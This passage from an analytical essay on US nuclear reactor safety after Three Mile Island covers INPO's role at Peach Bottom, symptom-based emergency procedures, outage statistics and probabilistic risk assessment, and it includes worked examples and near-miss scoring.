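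Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after General Electric engineers told it that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers first told managers what they had seen, and went to the NRC when nothing changed. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the order mainly to the operators' inattention and the failure of plant and corporate managers to identify and correct it.

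At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly reviewing it with the panel. It also continued to blame plant staff for the problem, an explanation the NRC's commissioners did not accept when they met its managers in September. That month INPO evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5. When an INPO team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

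The company had interviewed its staff about the sleeping but at first refused to let INPO see the results. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In December, INPO's representative finally read the material, a stack of paper about seven inches thick with no written analysis. People interviewed said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band and paper-ball fights.

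In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the conduct of the shifts "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but put the overall responsibility on headquarters. The company had removed shift staff and the plant manager from their jobs, he wrote, but had apparently held nobody in the corporate organisation to account. He doubted that the same managers would behave differently in new positions. He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL and the plant's co-owners as well as the NRC.

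Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January, with a covering letter accepting full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The oil spill commission reported that several top executives eventually lost their jobs. In April the company produced a comprehensive response to the shutdown order. NRC staff wrote that this had taken "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

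The oil spill commission described Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power, and wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC's order. Pate's chronology supports the first claim better than the second. INPO understood the attitudes at Peach Bottom as early as 1984, but its scheduled visits did not reveal how common it was for operators to sleep on duty, and more than two years of private warnings did not change the management. The plant stayed open for over a year after INPO first gave it a rating of 5.

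INPO became much more effective once the NRC had closed the plant. Philadelphia Electric had to convince the regulator before it could restart the plant, so it could no longer treat INPO's opinion as advice. INPO could say with authority that the trouble lay in the head office, because it had evaluated the plant year after year and had also sent a team to headquarters. The NRC could shut a plant, but a government agency would have found it harder to tell a board that it needed different executives.

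### What INPO depends on, and what its critics say

INPO has no legal power. If a member does not respond, INPO can take the matter from the chief executive to the board of directors, and eventually suspend the company's membership. Suspension would be a serious threat because of what NEIL and the NRC might then do. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Ellis told the oil spill commission that in some cases during its first 15 years, INPO persuaded companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with a safety problem. The companies presumably knew that a regulator might order the same thing.

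The NRC and INPO have a written agreement to share some data and let NRC staff observe some of INPO's work. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it first tells the utility, which should report the violation. If the utility does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

The small number of members also matters, because a few dozen chief executives can sit in one room, know one another and remember what each promised last year. Ellis added that the utilities used essentially the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. For these reasons, he doubted that other industries could copy the arrangement.

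Keeping the grades private is harder to defend, because people who live near a plant cannot find out whether it has a 1 or a 4. INPO argues that utility staff speak frankly to evaluators because they expect INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. It therefore expects members to keep its reports inside the company and to avoid using them in lawsuits.

This is a good argument for protecting interviews and event reports, but a weaker one for hiding the grade, which is a single number and doesn't expose any employee. However, if the grade were public, executives would fight much harder over it because it could move the share price, and evaluators might hesitate to give a 4. Even without the grade, the public can read the NRC's inspection findings.

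Peach Bottom shows a different drawback of secrecy. For more than two years, INPO gave its warnings mainly to the same two executives, who were part of the problem. The company acted after its board, insurer, co-owners and regulator had all seen or been offered the same evidence. Getting it to act required telling people with power over the executives, but not publishing the grade. INPO's policy now provides for going to the board when a chief executive does not respond.

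A second objection is that the industry pays for INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial under this arrangement, and has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting plants with too little rigour or scepticism. One utility would find it hard to buy a good grade, because the others also pay for INPO and want to know if another plant is dangerous. But if a new standard would force every plant to make the same expensive change, all the utilities might prefer leniency. INPO's board would then be deciding whether to impose costs on its own members, and the public would have to rely on the NRC.

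Some critics also worry about capture, meaning that inspectors come to see things as the companies they inspect do. Two-thirds of the evaluation team that the oil spill commission described came from utilities and would return to them. But they knew the work, and someone who runs a maintenance department is likely to notice when another is in trouble. The government struggles to hire such people, while INPO matches industry salaries. INPO has also recruited presidents from outside the industry, and a council of outsiders advises its board.

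Pate's letter does not seem like the work of an organisation captured by the industry, but it was written nearly 40 years ago. By 2010 at least 80% of sites had one of the top two grades. Plants had improved greatly by then, which may fully explain the grades. Evaluators may also have become more lenient, but the public cannot check because it sees neither the grades nor the reports behind them.

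### The reactor startups of 2026

Dozens of organisations in the United States now want to build new types of reactor, and most of them have never built one. Established utilities are members of INPO, and companies that design reactors can join its supplier programme. In April 2026 the programme had 11 reactor vendors, including Westinghouse and newer firms such as TerraPower and X-energy, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Place said these companies were most of the front-runners.

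Most of the companies closest to switching on a reactor were outside INPO. The Department of Energy was running a pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustain a chain reaction by 4 July. Of the nine companies taking part, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier programme. Camacho asked the other eight about their plans. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

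An adviser to Aalo said that INPO's methods would need careful adapting to small reactors, and that the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee them. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought money was a major obstacle. He said that startups question any expense that does not directly add to profit, and that newcomers have not seen the reliability gains that older utilities credit to INPO. Secrecy is another obstacle. Place told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their designs, so INPO was negotiating nondisclosure agreements.

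Waiting is reasonable while a company's reactor is still a design, but harder to justify once the reactor is running. POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reported in November that five reactor designs had achieved a sustained chain reaction since June.

Rees's argument should also apply to the startups. If one had a serious accident, investors and the public would probably turn against the others, and against the older plants too. But the utilities had the same shared interest before 1979, and it took Three Mile Island to make them act on it. The startups also have less to bind them together. They compete for the same customers and investors, and their designs differ. Many of the reactors they plan to build would have an electrical output below 100 megawatts, too small to fall under the shared liability in the Price-Anderson Act.

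They may not have a strong regulator either. The pilot reactors operate under the authority of the Department of Energy, and in January Place said that INPO had not yet decided what its role there would be. The NRC planned to reduce inspections at existing plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Fewer NRC inspections may be reasonable for a utility inside INPO, although INPO has also cut back its visits to the better plants. A startup outside INPO would get less scrutiny from both the NRC and INPO.

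Companies will face some pressure to join later. Those that apply for an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet federal training rules, for which INPO runs the accreditation. Insurers also use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

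## Operator training after Three Mile Island, and the safety record that followed

INPO was the industry's own response to Three Mile Island, and the NRC's was the TMI Action Plan of 1980, which told utilities to train their operators better and redesign their control rooms. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that American utilities had 12 full-scale simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. These simulators are working copies of a control room driven by a computer model of the plant. It also reports that the number of training staff grew eightfold in the decade after the accident, while the number of operating reactors grew by two-thirds.

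The Kemeny Commission found that the Babcock & Wilcox simulator on which Met Ed's operators practised could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so more hours on it would not have shown them the situation they faced on 28 March. Newer simulators had to reproduce small leaks and several failures at once.

INPO began accrediting training programmes. To keep its accreditation, a utility has to show that its courses are based on an analysis of what each job requires, and that it revises them when people make mistakes at work.

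The NRC also required a shift technical advisor, an engineer on duty day and night who could reach the control room within ten minutes. The advisor worked out what the plant was doing while the operators ran it. During the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer took three-quarters of an hour to arrive and help.

Utilities had to check their control rooms for misleading instruments, such as the relief valve's indicator light. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements* covers these reviews, a new display that gathers the few most important safety measurements in one place, and the rewriting of emergency procedures, which was probably the deepest change.

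### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before 1979, each emergency procedure dealt with one event, such as a loss of feedwater or a broken steam pipe. Operators had to work out what had gone wrong before choosing a procedure. Kelly and Williams (1981), in *Abnormal transient operating procedures for nuclear power plants*, explained why this often failed. Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, was almost certainly the Joseph Kelly who had investigated the event at Davis-Besse.

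Operators who mistook a small leak for a broken steam pipe would follow the wrong instructions, and might be well into the accident before realising it. If two things failed, they needed two procedures, which could conflict. Writing a procedure for every combination of failures would only have given operators more to choose from. Kelly and Williams thought that most operators relied on training and intuition at first, then looked for the closest matching procedure to check what they had done. The old procedures also gave little help when the equipment they called for was out of order, as Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*.

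Babcock & Wilcox searched its old procedures, records of real events and diagrams of possible failures for something the accidents had in common. Almost no alarm identified a particular event by itself. But however an accident began, it upset the flow of heat from the core to the water and on to the steam generators in one of a few ways. So the company asked operators to watch for three symptoms: water in the primary circuit too close to boiling, steam generators removing too little heat, and steam generators removing too much.

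Subcooling is how far the water's temperature is below its boiling point. The boiling point depends on the pressure, so the new display plotted pressure against temperature and included the boiling curve. An operator could see whether the reactor's water was below its boiling point. One procedure covered everything that followed a scram, or rapid reactor shutdown, and the operator could respond to a symptom before knowing its cause.

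### The 1979 accident under the new procedures

The Babcock & Wilcox *Abnormal Transient Operating Guidelines* (1981), a draft for the Oconee plant, are detailed enough to compare with the events at Three Mile Island. Kelly and Williams plotted the first 20 minutes of the accident on the new display, which shows the state of the plant at each stage.

| Time after scram | State of the plant | The 1981 guidelines | The crew in 1979 |
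|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | Low pressure starts the injection pumps | Check that the pumps are running and close the block valve | Left the block valve open for over two hours |
| Under 4 minutes | The water loses its margin below boiling | Turn off the main coolant pumps, inject at the maximum rate and stop draining water | Cut injection back and began draining water |
| 5 to 8 minutes | The reactor's water is 28 to 44°C hotter than the steam generators | Raise the water level in the steam generators | Found the closed feedwater valves at 8 minutes |
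| 15 to 20 minutes | The steam generators work again, but the water is still at boiling point | Keep injecting until the water is safely below boiling | Kept injection low for about three hours |

The guidelines required the crew to close the block valve behind the relief valve whenever the pressure fell far enough to start the injection pumps, even if they didn't know the relief valve had stuck. If they missed that step, the instructions for lost subcooling repeated it. The leak would probably have ended within minutes.

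The guidelines also now required operators to wait until the water was safely below boiling before cutting back injection, whatever the level in the pressurizer. Bert Dunn had proposed essentially this rule in February 1978. His colleagues had worried about filling the circuit completely, and the guidelines addressed this with a procedure for cooling the plant down with no steam cushion and a warning not to exceed the reactor vessel's pressure limits.

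The instructions for lost subcooling tell operators to turn off the main coolant pumps, even though the core at Three Mile Island overheated after the crew did so. Running pumps can drive more water out through a leak, and the core is in danger if they stop later with the circuit half empty. Turning them off early is safe only if injection keeps the core covered, so the instructions call for both.

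The procedures were written after the accident, so unsurprisingly they would have prevented it, but the company also tested them more widely by imposing several failures at once on a simulator and having operators walk through the steps at the plant. According to *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, the method could in theory produce effective procedures, but different accidents can share symptoms. A burst tube in a steam generator, for example, drains the primary circuit like any other leak, but the water can escape from the plant through the steam system, so the operators have to respond differently. The Oconee draft therefore sends them to a separate section if radiation alarms sound on the steam lines.

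These changes took years. The NRC sent owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors its *Safety Evaluation of "Abnormal Transient Operating Guidelines"* (1983) four and a half years after the accident. The owners then had to turn the guidelines into procedures for their own plants and train every crew to use them.

### Unplanned outages, 1976 to 1991

David and colleagues tested whether plants had less trouble as the changes took effect. They measured trouble by unplanned outages, the shutdowns that follow a fault or a mistake. Their sample was the 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. They followed each plant to the end of 1991, which gave them 5,349 operating spells, each running from one restart to the next shutdown.

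The raw rate of unplanned outages fell from roughly ten per year of running in 1976–79 to seven or eight in 1980–85 and four in 1986–91. But the risk varies within a spell of running, and it tends to be higher after a long shutdown for repairs. David and colleagues therefore used a proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients survive. It estimates the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of a spell, given that the plant is still running, and lets each plant have its own level of risk in each period. They adjusted for the length of the previous outage, the time since refuelling and whether the plant was in its first year. They counted a spell that ended in a planned shutdown only as evidence that the plant had run that long without an unplanned outage.

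With these adjustments, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79 (margin of error 13 to 27%), and 49% lower in 1986–91 (44 to 54%). Most of the improvement came after 1985, which the raw counts do not show.

The riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The estimated risk at Oconee's first reactor fell from 68% above the original average to half that average. The four reactors with the highest estimated risk in 1986–91 were two at Turkey Point in Florida and two at Peach Bottom, the plant INPO had given its lowest grade.

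Plants with unusually bad records tend to look better later by chance alone. David and colleagues thought this an implausible explanation for the improvement, because the plants with the best records stayed about where they were. That is mostly right, but the only three plants whose estimated risk rose were among the six that had started lowest, so chance may explain some of the narrowing of the gap between plants. It cannot explain why the average estimated risk across all 47 plants halved.

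### Who deserves the credit

Plants usually improve as their staff gain experience, but the gains shrink with time, and most of these plants were entering or well into their second decade when the improvement accelerated. David and colleagues argue that this timing fits better with reforms that took years to complete than with experience. The concentration of the improvement at the worst plants also fits with reform, since the NRC and INPO would both have started there.

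The study cannot show whether the Action Plan or INPO mattered more, because they began within months of each other and both applied to every plant. The NRC also closed several badly run plants for years in the late 1980s, which may have made INPO more persuasive, as it did at Peach Bottom.

Utilities' financial incentives changed at the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in tighter NRC regulation, but add that state and local commissions became more likely to stop utilities from recovering their operating costs. Outages were already expensive because a utility had to buy replacement electricity. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 plants that improved significantly saved $48 million a year. A utility could therefore have wanted fewer outages for financial reasons alone, regardless of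 what either inspectorate thought.

Benson credits the improvement to the 1974 reorganisation of regulation rather than to the accident. A regulator without a duty to promote nuclear power might well have made plants safer in time, even without the accident. The outage study cannot rule this out, because its data begin in 1976, after the NRC had taken over. But the new agency failed to warn other plants about the operators' error at Davis-Besse, so the reorganisation was not enough by itself. The accident also better explains why most of the improvement came after 1985.

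There is a little evidence that training in particular helped. In the raw counts, the number of outages per year of operation that began with an operator's error fell by about three-quarters between the first period and the last, while the number that began with an equipment failure fell by about 60%. However, outages with neither cause rose from 3.4% to 9% of the total. If many of those were really operators' errors, the difference between the two declines disappears.

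### What outages leave out

A sudden scram at high power strains equipment and gives safety systems another chance to fail. More than 70% of the unplanned outages began with one, so having fewer is a real gain. David and colleagues considered whether utilities had simply made their reactors slower to shut down, but thought this unlikely under the NRC's closer scrutiny, especially after 1984, when it began requiring reports of every event that called on the safety systems.

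Outages show only how often trouble begins. Simulators and symptom-based procedures mainly affect what happens after that, which the study doesn't measure. The plant with the lowest outage risk in 1976–79 was Three Mile Island Unit 1, whose relief valve had the same flaw as the one in Unit 2, where the accident happened.

### Plants sold into competitive markets

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. A regulated utility could usually pass its costs on to customers. The new owners lost income whenever a reactor was shut down, which gave them a reason to prevent faults, but also to postpone repairs and keep the reactor running.

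Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how reactors that were sold changed with how unsold reactors changed over the same years. After the sales, safety improved on the measures she used, and the plants generated more electricity. Lei and Tsai (2019) found a much smaller effect. Neither result gives much support to the fear that competition would make owners careless. But the NRC and INPO continued to inspect all these reactors, so the studies provide little evidence of how commercial owners would behave without inspection. They also would not capture slow damage that nobody has found yet.

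### The record since 1979

American reactors now average less than one unplanned scram a year. The NRC gives a plant extra attention if it has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation. Judging from the raw counts, the average plant in the late 1970s had almost six.

No American power reactor has had core damage since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than the outage figures. The country's power reactors ran for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for more than 4,500 since. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident in those 5,000 reactor-years would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first 500. The record since 1979 rules out, at the 95% level, only rates above about one accident in 1,500 reactor-years. With some 95 reactors in operation, that rate would still mean an accident about every 16 years.

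## Probabilistic risk assessment: from a disputed study to a routine tool

Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their rate precisely, so engineers calculate it. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into steps that happen often enough to count, such as a pump failing to start, and work out how often all the steps would occur together. The assessment also shows which repair or training course would reduce the risk most, which is often more useful to a utility than the total risk.

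### A small example

The analyst first lists the initiating events, meaning the faults that upset a plant and make it depend on its safety systems. For each one the analyst draws an event tree, which branches wherever a system or the crew could succeed or fail. Each path that ends in damaged fuel is an accident sequence. The core damage frequency is the sum over all these sequences:

$$\text{core damage frequency} = \sum_i f_i \times p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \cdots$$

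Here *f* is the yearly frequency of sequence *i*'s initiating event, and each *p* is the probability of one failure, given the failures before it.

In the earlier example, the plant loses its normal feedwater once a year, the relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the crew misreads a stuck valve one time in ten. If the valve closes, the plant still needs emergency feedwater, which fails one time in 1,000. If emergency feedwater fails, the crew can still cool the core by injecting water and letting it out as steam, but fails to do so one time in ten. These numbers are illustrative.

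| Relief valve | What happens next | Times per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes | Emergency feedwater works | 0.979 | Safe |
| Closes | Emergency feedwater fails, crew cools the core another way | 0.0009 | Safe |
| Closes | Emergency feedwater fails, crew does not cool the core | 0.0001 | Damaged |
| Sticks open | Crew recognises the leak | 0.018 | Safe |
| Sticks open | Crew misreads the leak | 0.002 | Damaged |

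The core damage frequency is 0.0021 per year, or about once in 480 years, and the stuck valve accounts for 95% of it. Training that cut misreadings to one in 100 would reduce the frequency to about once in 3,400 years. A perfect emergency feedwater system would reduce the original frequency by only 5%.

The figure of one in 1,000 for emergency feedwater would come from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a whole system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts or mistakes that could cause it. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a worker leaving the valves on both lines shut, they fail together about one time in 1,000.

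The chance that a crew misreads the leak is the hardest number to estimate. Rogovin's inquiry looked at an incident in August 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland, where a relief valve stuck open on a Westinghouse reactor and the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell. The crew shut the line within two or three minutes, but the investigators found no indication of how they had realised so fast, according to extracts that the NRC official Denton (1980) sent to a member of the public. The crew at Davis-Besse took about 20 minutes, and the crew at Three Mile Island took over two hours. If half of all crews misread the leak, the example plant would damage its core about once in 100 years.

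### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

For the first two decades of nuclear power, regulators had no such calculation. In 1956 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", as Walker and Wellock recount. A year later Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

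In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a proper estimate of accident risk. About 60 people worked on it for three years, adapting methods from the Defense Department and NASA. The NRC, which had taken over regulation by then, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The study estimated that a reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 years. According to its executive summary, a person's yearly chance of dying was one in five billion from an accident at any of 100 reactors and one in two million from lightning.

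Some officials had wanted this kind of comparison from the start, to prove that reactors were safe. According to an NRC history, the team presented its low probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were. The summary's charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident, to match the figures for fires and plane crashes. This left out later cancers, which the summary discussed separately.

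Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group, the Lewis Committee, to review them. The committee reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had "greatly understated" their margins of error, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of about five in either direction. The committee also called event trees and fault trees the best available tool for estimating such probabilities, given adequate data.

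In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review and announced that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, though it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. That was sensible, but its staff seem to have heard mainly the criticism. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979), the commissioners' remarks left the staff with little motivation to apply the method.

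### What the accident changed

Two months after the NRC's statement, the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission's staff went back to the 1975 study and found that Rasmussen's team had considered this failure. The team had used experience with relief valves to estimate how likely it was and had written that the operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown.

The team had also concluded that small leaks and upsets such as lost feedwater contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe. The NRC kept concentrating on large breaks, partly because it assumed that equipment designed for them would also cope with small ones. The Kemeny Commission's staff, citing an NRC official's testimony, wrote that the agency had taken the study as confirmation that it was regulating well.

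The study's event trees had already revealed a weak point at the Surry plant in Virginia, and a resulting change in inspection procedures made one of the main accident sequences there 20 times less likely.

The commission's staff also calculated that the study's best estimates implied a 13% chance of an accident by the time of Three Mile Island, and its upper estimates an 80% chance after 400 reactor-years. They must have counted milder accidents as well as full meltdowns, because one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years implies a chance of only about 2%. The staff concluded that the accident was within the predicted range, but a range from 13% to 80% is compatible with almost anything, so this does little to support the study's numbers. The accident is better evidence for the study's ranking of dangers, which the Lewis Committee had not disputed.

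The NRC soon used the method to check the reliability of auxiliary feedwater at every American plant. In 1988 it issued Generic Letter 88-20, telling each utility to examine its plants systematically for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Utilities generally did this with a probabilistic risk assessment.

Meanwhile the NRC was redoing the 1975 study for five plants, in a project called NUREG-1150. It reported that years of analysis and operation had revealed failures that Rasmussen's team had not properly recognised, including leaks through the seals of the main coolant pumps. One such seal had failed at the Robinson plant in South Carolina on 1 May 1975, five months before the *Reactor Safety Study* came out.

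### Risk in licensing and inspection

A risk assessment ranks equipment by how much its failure would add to the core damage frequency. A relief valve that often sticks open would rank near the top, even if, like the one at Three Mile Island, it was not labeled "safety-related".

The ranking can also justify less attention to equipment that contributes little to risk. Under guidance the NRC first issued in 1998, a utility that calculates the effect on risk can ask to change its licence, for example to allow more time for repairing a pump. The NRC regards an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. It considers increases up to ten times larger if the plant's total is below one in 10,000 per year. The utility must also show that it keeps adequate safety margins and backup systems. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because it combines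 risk calculations with engineering judgement.

In principle, probabilistic risk assessment helps a utility spend money where it prevents the most harm. But the company that benefits from a low risk estimate usually also calculates it, so the NRC needs staff who can challenge the assumptions. In *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, Kee and Johnson found that some applications had been more successful than others, and concluded that the regulator's role in reviewing these analyses conflicted with the owner's role in some narrow but important areas, especially design decisions.

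The NRC also uses the method to rate the seriousness of its inspectors' findings. It estimates how much a utility's mistake raised the chance of core damage and gives the finding a colour. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher.

### Scoring near misses

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the NRC's search for near misses, uses the same mathematics to score past events. In the example above, a plant that had lost feedwater and had a valve stuck open would score 0.1, the chance that its crew would misread the leak.

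The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a problem can also get a score if it is found without any upset. If workers found that both emergency feedwater pumps in the example had been out of order for a month, the core damage frequency would have been higher by 0.098 per year for a twelfth of a year, giving a score of about 0.008.

Analysts also check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time. A broken diesel generator is a modest problem on its own, but a more serious one if the plant's other generator was down for maintenance that week. An NRC finding about a single utility mistake could miss this combination.

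Besides Three Mile Island, the NRC lists 57 events since 1969 with scores of at least one in 1,000. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored highest, at 0.4. An engineer started it while using a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The next highest score, 0.3, was for an event at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978. Faulty instruments indicated that the steam generators had enough water, so the operators were slow to add more and the generators boiled dry.

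The September 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored only 0.001. That looks too low, because the crew had cut back the injection pumps, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. The low power at Davis-Besse may explain part of the low score, but the NRC's summary of the event still describes only the stuck valve, not the pumps. The accuracy of a score depends on how well the analyst accounts for the crew's actions.

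The number of serious near misses has fallen sharply. Of the 57 events, 41 happened before 1980, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one since, at Davis-Besse in 2002. Until 1992, analysts used simplified calculations that may have exaggerated some of the early scores, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop while the number of reactors was growing.

Smaller precursors still occur. Utilities submitted 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts set aside 141 of them after a first look. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts ten precursors that year, including one that the NRC found without a report from the utility. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. The raw count can be a poor guide to risk, since two of the 74, both losses of power from the grid, carried about 65% of the combined risk. Precursors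 involving failures of emergency diesel generators had also become more frequent, with 16 in three years, equal to the highest number on record.

NRC (2026) reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes any near miss with a score of one in 1,000 or more.

### Did the assessments make plants safer?

In *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions*, Blanco, Caro and Corbett (2019) used the orders under Generic Letter 88-20 to test whether doing a risk assessment helped. They analysed more than 25,000 event reports from 101 American reactors between 1985 and 1998. Their statistical model compared the monthly number of safety-related disruptions at each reactor before and after its operator submitted an assessment, so permanent differences between reactors could not affect the result. The model also allowed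 for trends over time.

After the submissions, disruptions were between 8% and 27% lower. The UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* gives an average of 12%, and 27% for plants that had already begun using the method before the NRC required it. The early adopters may have done better because the benefits take years to appear, or because later plants had already copied the early adopters' improvements.

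Blanco and colleagues suggest that the assessments helped plants learn, because the rate of recurring events fell by 42%. This is plausible, since an analyst who has to estimate how often a pump fails will notice that it keeps failing for the same reason. But the drop in repeat failures cannot explain most of the improvement, although the UCLA summary says it does. By the summary's own figures, repeat failures fell from 4.5% of events to 1.8%. If a plant had 100 events before its assessment and 88 afterwards, repeat failures would account for only about three of the 12 it avoided.

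The estimated savings also seem too large to credit to the assessments alone. Production costs fell by $20.6 million, while an assessment cost less than $1 million. A utility that took its assessment seriously was probably also improving its maintenance and management, and the model cannot fully separate these effects. The study is reasonable evidence that assessments led to fewer disruptions, but it does not measure the accuracy of the calculated core damage frequencies.

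### What the calculations can miss

Failures with a shared cause were a problem from the beginning. In 1973 all three auxiliary feedwater pumps at a Turkey Point reactor in Florida failed to start automatically because workers had not installed the fuses in their starting circuits. In 1975 resin beads clogged the strainers of all three pumps at Kewaunee in Wisconsin. Multiplying the pumps' individual failure rates would have made either event look almost impossible.

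Analysts now add shared causes to their fault trees, as in the example above. They can estimate how often familiar ones occur, but an unfamiliar one may be missing from the tree. In *Identification of Common Cause Initiating Events Using the NEA IRS Database* (2007), the Swedish nuclear regulator SKI still ranked events that disable several backup systems at once as the highest concern.

Human errors are harder to include, especially harmful actions as opposed to failures to act. Rogovin's investigators observed that designers worry about machines not acting when they should, but with operators they should worry about people acting when they should not. After Davis-Besse lost feedwater in 1985, operators trying to start a protection system mistakenly cut off emergency feedwater to both steam generators. An analyst who considered only whether the crew would start the system in time would have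 missed this error.

In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) argued that the assessments took for granted that utilities followed the rules and that the design had no hidden faults. He also argued that they gave too little weight to ageing equipment and workers' mistakes, and ignored the chance that the reactor vessel might fail.

Peach Bottom illustrates his point about rules. It was one of the five plants in NUREG-1150, and its calculated core damage frequency for accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant was below one in 100,000 per year. Yet the NRC had shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on shift, and an estimate of how quickly an alert crew responds does not apply to a sleeping one. Davis-Besse had seven of the 57 serious near misses, more than any other plant, which also suggests that how a company runs its plant affects safety in ways that a list of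 parts does not capture.

Poor management partly shows up in the data, because badly maintained pumps fail more often. But it can also weaken many systems at once, and the effect of such a shared cause is very hard to quantify. INPO inspections, in which teams watch how people work, therefore complement risk assessments.

Analysts can also leave out whole categories of danger. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and high winds followed in 2020. In 2024 most of these models still did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although the Browns Ferry fire has the highest score on the NRC's list. Analysts have to consider these separately, often with less precise methods. Underestimating a hazard can be as serious as omitting it, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi showed in 2011.

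Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, point out that nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. They report that plants' own assessments had missed 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Of the events they collected that could have affected the safety of a reactor core, about a quarter occurred while the reactor was shut down or changing power, so an assessment that covers only full power also leaves out many such events.

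The results for different plants can vary by a factor of 100. Some of this variation reflects real differences in equipment and location, but some comes from the quality and scope of the analysis. The NRC warned in NUREG-1150 that readers should treat frequencies below one in 100,000 with caution. A very low number may mean that the plant is very safe, or that the analyst left out whatever is now most likely to go wrong. This matters most when a utility uses the number to justify postponing work, as one did with an inspection at Davis-Besse in 2001.

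### Calculated and observed accident rates

Near misses are a better check on the calculations than accidents because there are more of them. Each near miss has a score, the chance that it would have ended in core damage, so the sum of the scores estimates how many accidents the country should have expected. The scores of the 57 events add up to about 1.06, and the United States had one accident.

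Almost all of that total, about 1.0, comes from events before 1980, when American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years. This suggests a rate of about one accident in 500 reactor-years, roughly 40 times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contribute 0.7 of the total, so this rate depends heavily on two uncertain scores. Without them it would still be about one in 1,700. The Lewis Committee was right about the margins of error, and the true risk in the 1970s was probably well above the study's estimate.

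Since 1980 the scores have added up to only 0.06 over more than 4,500 reactor-years, or about one accident per 70,000 reactor-years. Including smaller precursors would raise this rate somewhat. The scores also come from models with the same gaps as the assessments they are used to check, so they may be too low. Even so, they are better evidence of a large improvement than the absence of accidents is.

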